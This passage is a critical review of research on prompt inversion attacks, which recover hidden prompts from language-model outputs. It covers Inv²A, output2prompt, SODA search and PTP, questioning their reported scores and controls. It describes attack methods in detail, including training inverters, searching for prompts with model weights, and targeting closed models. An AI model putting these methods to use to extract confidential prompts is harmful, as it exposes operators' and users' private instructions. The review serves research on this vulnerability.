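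Other tests used target models without this fine-tuning. On a public version of Llama-2 7B Chat, compressed to 4 bits per weight, Inv²A scored 36.1 BLEU and output2prompt scored 35.1. The compression may have made Llama-2 a worse decoder, but the one-point lead is consistent with fine-tuning having helped Inv²A in the main test. On four other models from the Llama and Qwen families, Inv²A led by 1.9 to 9.3 points on familiar prompts.

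Inv²A's lead was larger on Anthropic HH, the unfamiliar collection, where its BLEU averaged 19.6 over those four models, compared with 9.1 for output2prompt and 18.1 for GPT-4o with four examples. Using a modern language model to write the guess seems to help most when the hidden prompt is unlike the training prompts.

Ye and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and report that Inv²A matched output2prompt with 20 to 30% as much. This is plausible, since its decoder doesn't have to learn to write prompts from scratch. But that figure includes only the data used to train the inverter, not the 50,000 examples per collection that the decoder had already learned from.

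### Which parts of Inv²A matter

Ye and colleagues removed or replaced parts one at a time to find out how much each contributed. Their baseline in these tests is lower than the average in the main results, so they probably used a different selection of prompts.

| Version | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Inv²A | 35.2 | 6.7 |
| Without the output's own text | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| Without the encoder, target fine-tuned to read the output | 26.5 | 3.9 |
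| Without the contrastive stage | 33.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2 as the decoder instead of the target | 33.4 | 6.6 |
| With one round of search | 36.0 | 7.1 |
| With two rounds of search | 36.1 | 7.1 |

Removing the output's own text causes the largest drop. Ye and colleagues describe the encoder's vectors as a cleaned-up version of the output that makes inversion possible, but the vectors alone gave less than half the full method's BLEU. A fine-tuned target model that read the text without any encoder scored higher. Inv²A evidently needs both the vectors and the text, perhaps because the text keeps details that the encoder discards.

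The contrastive stage and the search add much less. Removing the contrastive stage lowers BLEU by 1.3 points and exact match by 0.3 points, although the stage is central to the theory behind Inv²A. Ye and colleagues also checked whether the encoder makes outputs from the same prompt more alike. Over 20 prompts with 100 outputs each, average similarity rose from 81.8 with Llama-2's own embeddings to 97.3 with the encoder's vectors. They don't report the similarity between outputs from different prompts, so the encoder may have made all outputs more alike, not just those from the same prompt.

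### What the GPT-2 tests show

Ye and colleagues explain Inv²A with their Invariant Latent Space Hypothesis. The latent space is the set of hidden vectors that a model computes between its input and output. According to the hypothesis, a model that has learned to map prompts to outputs through this space also contains the reverse mapping, from outputs to prompts.

The main test used GPT-2 and 2,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions. The researchers put each output before its prompt and measured how probable GPT-2 found the prompt. Replacing words in the outputs with synonyms, swapping words or inserting random ones made the prompts less probable. Training GPT-2 to answer Alpaca prompts made the prompts more probable given the outputs. Llama-2 showed the same effect during training.

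Both results have simpler explanations. A question about solar energy is more probable after a paragraph about solar energy than after a damaged one, because the two texts share words and a subject. Training on Alpaca also fits a model to the style of Alpaca prompts, which raises their probability after almost any text. Ye and colleagues report no control that pairs each prompt with the output of a different prompt. If training raised the probability of these mismatched prompts just as much, the model would have learned the style of Alpaca prompts rather than how to recover a prompt from its output.

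They also trained GPT-2 in the reverse direction, from outputs to prompts, and checked whether it became better at answering. It gave the correct answers higher probabilities, but the answers it generated had lower BLEU scores. They suggest GPT-2 had overfitted to an unnatural task.

The ablation with Qwen2 is stronger evidence, and it counts against the hypothesis. Using Qwen2 as the decoder lowered BLEU by 1.8 points and barely lowered exact match, but the drop should be much larger if recovering the prompt depended on the target's own latent space. The GPT-2 tests show that a language model can link an output to its prompt to some degree, but Inv²A's results may only require a good general model as the decoder.

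### Whether the attacker needs the target's own weights

With Qwen2 as the decoder, an attacker using Inv²A needs the weights of an open model and outputs from the target to train on. The attacker could therefore try it on a closed commercial model, although Ye and colleagues tested only open ones.

Their transfer test may already have worked this way. Llama-2 13B uses vectors of 5,120 numbers, so it can't take as input the output of a projection built for the 4,096-number vectors of Llama-2 7B. Ye and colleagues write that they inserted the trained encoder into each new model without further fine-tuning, but they don't explain how they handled the mismatch. If they kept Llama-2 7B as the decoder, the scores for the other models didn't depend on those models' weights.

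Inv²A's reliance on a single output is justified by a setting in which several machines run the model in a chain and the attacker controls the last one. But that machine also receives hidden vectors from the one before it. *GPT, But Backwards* describes attacks on such shared systems that use the vectors at every position of the prompt to recover its tokens one by one, which it considers an easier problem than inversion from outputs. An attacker at the end of the chain would therefore have little reason to work from text. Inv²A makes more sense for an answer that somebody has published without the question.

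An attacker with the weights can also search for the prompt without training an inverter. The search method in *GPT, But Backwards*, called SODA, starts with an equal blend of all vocabulary tokens at each position of the prompt. It adjusts the blends step by step to bring the target closer to producing the observed text, then reads off the strongest token at each position. For an output generated at temperature 0, it tries to minimise

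$$\Phi(x') = \sum_{i}\Big[\max_a p(a \mid x', y_{<i}) - p(y_i \mid x', y_{<i})\Big]$$

Each term compares the probability of the target's most likely token with that of the observed token. The sum is zero for the true prompt, but also for any other prompt that leads to the same text.

The test used a model with only 33 million parameters and prompts of one to three random tokens. The search found 0.7% of the prompts from one token of output, 9.1% from ten tokens and 16.7% from a hundred. It found 69.0% when it also had the top token's score at each step, and 94.1% when it had all the scores. The search can therefore find prompts this short when it has enough information. Some of its failures with text alone may still come from stopping the search after 1,000 steps, since text guides it less than scores do.

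Random tokens are harder to recover than real prompts of the same length, because no prior can help. Even so, a hundred tokens of output were usually not enough to identify three prompt tokens by likelihood alone.

### PTP reads the response backwards

Suhail and colleagues trained a language model to do previous-token prediction (PTP), which means it predicts each token from the ones after it, rather than from the ones before it as an ordinary language model does. Given a response, the model can continue backward past the first word to predict the prompt.

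In practice, they reverse the order of the tokens and train a language model in the usual way. Here is an invented example, with whole words as tokens:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Observed response | The capital of Peru is Lima . |
| Reversed response, given to the inverter | . Lima is Peru of capital The |
| The inverter's continuation | ? Peru of capital the is What |
| Continuation reversed, which is the guess | What is the capital of Peru ? |

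The inverter guesses the question mark first, then "Peru", and reaches "What" last. Each choice depends on the response and on the part of the prompt that it has already written:

$$p(x \mid y) = \prod_{t=n}^{1} p(x_t \mid x_{t+1},\dots,x_n,\,y)$$

Probabilities can be multiplied in this order as correctly as from left to right, so writing backwards loses nothing in principle.

Suhail and colleagues made training text by prompting Qwen3-0.6B with each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time, and letting it continue up to 256 tokens. Given only "Additionally", for example, Qwen wrote a question about the health benefits of chocolate. They generated fresh text on every pass through the vocabulary, reversed it, and used it to train an inverter, a second model with the same design as Qwen but starting from random weights. They then fine-tuned the inverter on 400 real prompts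 from ShareGPT followed by Qwen's responses, all reversed.

One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens and takes an hour on an A100 graphics processor. Training output2prompt uses up to 123 million tokens of output, so PTP needs less text from the target if it makes no more than three passes. Suhail and colleagues don't report how many passes they made.

The paper describes the method as fully black-box, since it uses no weights or probabilities. But it needs a target that will continue from a bare token. A commercial chatbot treats any input as a message to answer, so an outsider may not be able to collect the same kind of text. Exact recovery also requires the target's tokenizer, as the paper acknowledges.

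### The ShareGPT test and its unusual scores

Suhail and colleagues compared PTP with their retrained versions of output2prompt on the 100 ShareGPT test prompts. The best retrained version was trained on Instructions-2M and on the same 400 ShareGPT prompts as PTP.

| Score | PTP | Best output2prompt variant |
|---|---|---|
| "Exact match" | 64.8 | 25.4 |
| BLEU | 63.1 | 40.6 |
| Token F1 | 63.6 | 21.0 |
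| ROUGE-L | 67.0 | 69.9 |
| BERT F1 | 80.7 | 84.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 86.1 | 89.4 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. BERT F1 compares the texts word by word using embeddings. PTP won on the first three scores and lost on the other three. Suhail and colleagues write that PTP does substantially better on all measures of token overlap, but output2prompt scored higher on ROUGE-L, which is one of those measures.

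The first row can't be the usual exact-match rate, since it exceeds token F1 for both inverters. With 100 prompts and one guess for each, an exact-match rate would also be a whole-number percentage, but output2prompt's score is 25.4%. A yes-or-no score with that average over 100 prompts would have a standard error of 4.4 points, but the reported margin is 3.0.

The score may instead be the share of tokens in the right position, which *GPT, But Backwards* reports separately as a partial match. Suppose the true prompt is "name the capital of Peru" and the guess is "please name the capital of Peru". The guess contains every word of the prompt in the right order and has an ordinary token F1 of 91, but the extra word shifts the others by one place, so no position matches. Such a score would explain how output2prompt could have a ROUGE-L of 70 and an "exact match" of 25. The token F1 of 21 must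 also come from an unusual calculation, because every token counted in ROUGE-L is also a shared token.

The BLEU scores look more ordinary. Because an exact guess has a BLEU of 100, they limit PTP's true exact-match rate to 63%.

PTP may come close to that limit. Suhail and colleagues found that its scores for individual prompts cluster near the top of the scale, with a smaller group much lower. If PTP recovered 62 prompts perfectly, the reported averages imply a cosine similarity of about 64 and a ROUGE-L of about 13 for the other 38, roughly what RPE scored on the whole test. Output2prompt's guesses seem more consistent, often close to the prompt but with some wording changed.

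Recovering six prompts in ten from one response each would be remarkable, since output2prompt recovered two in ten from 64 outputs in its original test. It therefore matters how much PTP's result depends on fine-tuning with 400 ShareGPT prompts. Suhail and colleagues say that this fine-tuning mostly teaches formatting. But when they fine-tuned PTP on 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M instead, its BLEU score on the ShareGPT test was only 25.8. Output2prompt scored 34.3 after training on the same collection, so PTP did worse on unfamiliar prompts.

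Bayes' rule suggests one reason. Starting once from every token in the vocabulary gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones, so the reversed text contains little information about which prompts people actually write. The model has to learn that prior from the fine-tuning prompts. Another possible reason is overlap between the training and test sets. People often share the same popular prompts online, and Suhail and colleagues don't mention removing near-copies before splitting the 500 prompts. But copies would also help PTP on the base version of Qwen, where its BLEU was only 40.6, so they probably can't explain the whole result.

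The main text and appendices also don't give the number of outputs output2prompt received. If it received 64, PTP's higher BLEU score from one response is a strong result. If it received one, output2prompt was used outside the conditions Zhang and colleagues designed it for.

To rule out the choice of model as the cause of PTP's lead, Suhail and colleagues rebuilt output2prompt with Qwen in place of T5. Its BLEU fell to between 4.5 and 6.0, and they concluded that PTP's lead comes from its training method. However, a BLEU this low suggests that the rebuilt inverter barely worked. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a model of the same general type as Qwen, to guess prompts from single outputs and got 26.5. Their targets and prompts were different, but a gap of 20 points makes the Qwen version a doubtful control.

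### Running the recovered prompts

Suhail and colleagues ran the recovered prompts through Qwen and compared the results with the original responses. Responses to PTP's prompts had a BLEU of 64.9 and a cosine similarity of 88.1, compared with 33.6 and 86.2 for the best output2prompt variant. The researchers take this as evidence that even inexact prompts from PTP make the target model behave much as the original prompts do.

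Most of the BLEU score could come from exact recoveries, though. If 62 prompts were recovered exactly and Qwen always chose the most likely token, the responses to those prompts would be identical to the originals. The other 38 responses would then average a BLEU of about 8 and a cosine similarity of about 69, which suggests that they covered subjects related to the originals in very different words.

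A guessed prompt can differ widely from the original. In one printed example, the original prompt asked whether it is appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors. PTP's guess was about a product "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier", and Qwen's new response advised diversifying suppliers. Suhail and colleagues describe the original and new responses as closely aligned.

### Responses from other models

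PTP's scores fell sharply when the responses came from Llama-2 7B Chat. BLEU dropped from 63 to 17 and ROUGE-L from 67 to 33, but cosine similarity only from 86 to 84. Llama-2 tokenizes text differently from Qwen, which matters for a method that learns token sequences. Output2prompt kept a BLEU above 30 on three models it hadn't trained on, though the prompts came from a familiar collection.

The Qwen-trained inverter also lost most of its ability to recover exact wording when given responses from GPT-4o. Its BERT F1 was 82.3, slightly higher than on Qwen's own responses, so that measure barely reflects the loss. The printed example uses the same question about finding out competitors' pricing strategies, which PTP recovered from Qwen's answer in one of seven attempts. From GPT-4o's answer, it guessed that the prompt asked for current and future trends in pricing strategies and for ways to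 increase market share.

### Whether chat models are easier to invert than base models

Suhail and colleagues found Qwen's chat version much easier to invert than its base version. BLEU was 63.1 and cosine similarity 86.1 for the chat model, compared with 40.6 and 74.4 for the base model. They conclude that training a model to follow instructions seems to make inversion easier. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with output2prompt, whose exact-match rate on the base version of Llama-2 7B was almost double its rate on the chat version.

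The number of outputs could explain the disagreement. A base model may repeat the prompt in one run and produce unrelated text in the next, while a chat model nearly always answers the question. Suppose a base model repeats its prompt in 10% of runs. An attacker with one output would have a 10% chance of seeing the prompt, but an attacker with 64 would have a 99.9% chance of seeing it at least once. Prompts would then be easier to recover from the base model when the attacker has many outputs, and from the chat model when the attacker has only one.

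The choice of target model may matter too. Logit2text and PILS, which use probabilities from a single run, also recovered prompts slightly better from the base version of Llama-2 than from the chat version. The only evidence so far that prompts are easier to recover from chat models comes from one small Qwen model.

Suhail and colleagues may not have run that model as a chatbot either. In one of their examples, the prompt is a request for steps to create an advertising campaign on Pinterest. The chat model's response begins "Let me know if there are any other steps I could take", which reads like another sentence from the user, and only then starts to answer. A chat model normally receives markers that show where the user's message ends. Without them, it may continue the message before answering, and the continuation can repeat words from the prompt. Here it repeated "steps I could take",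 and PTP's reconstruction included the same phrase.
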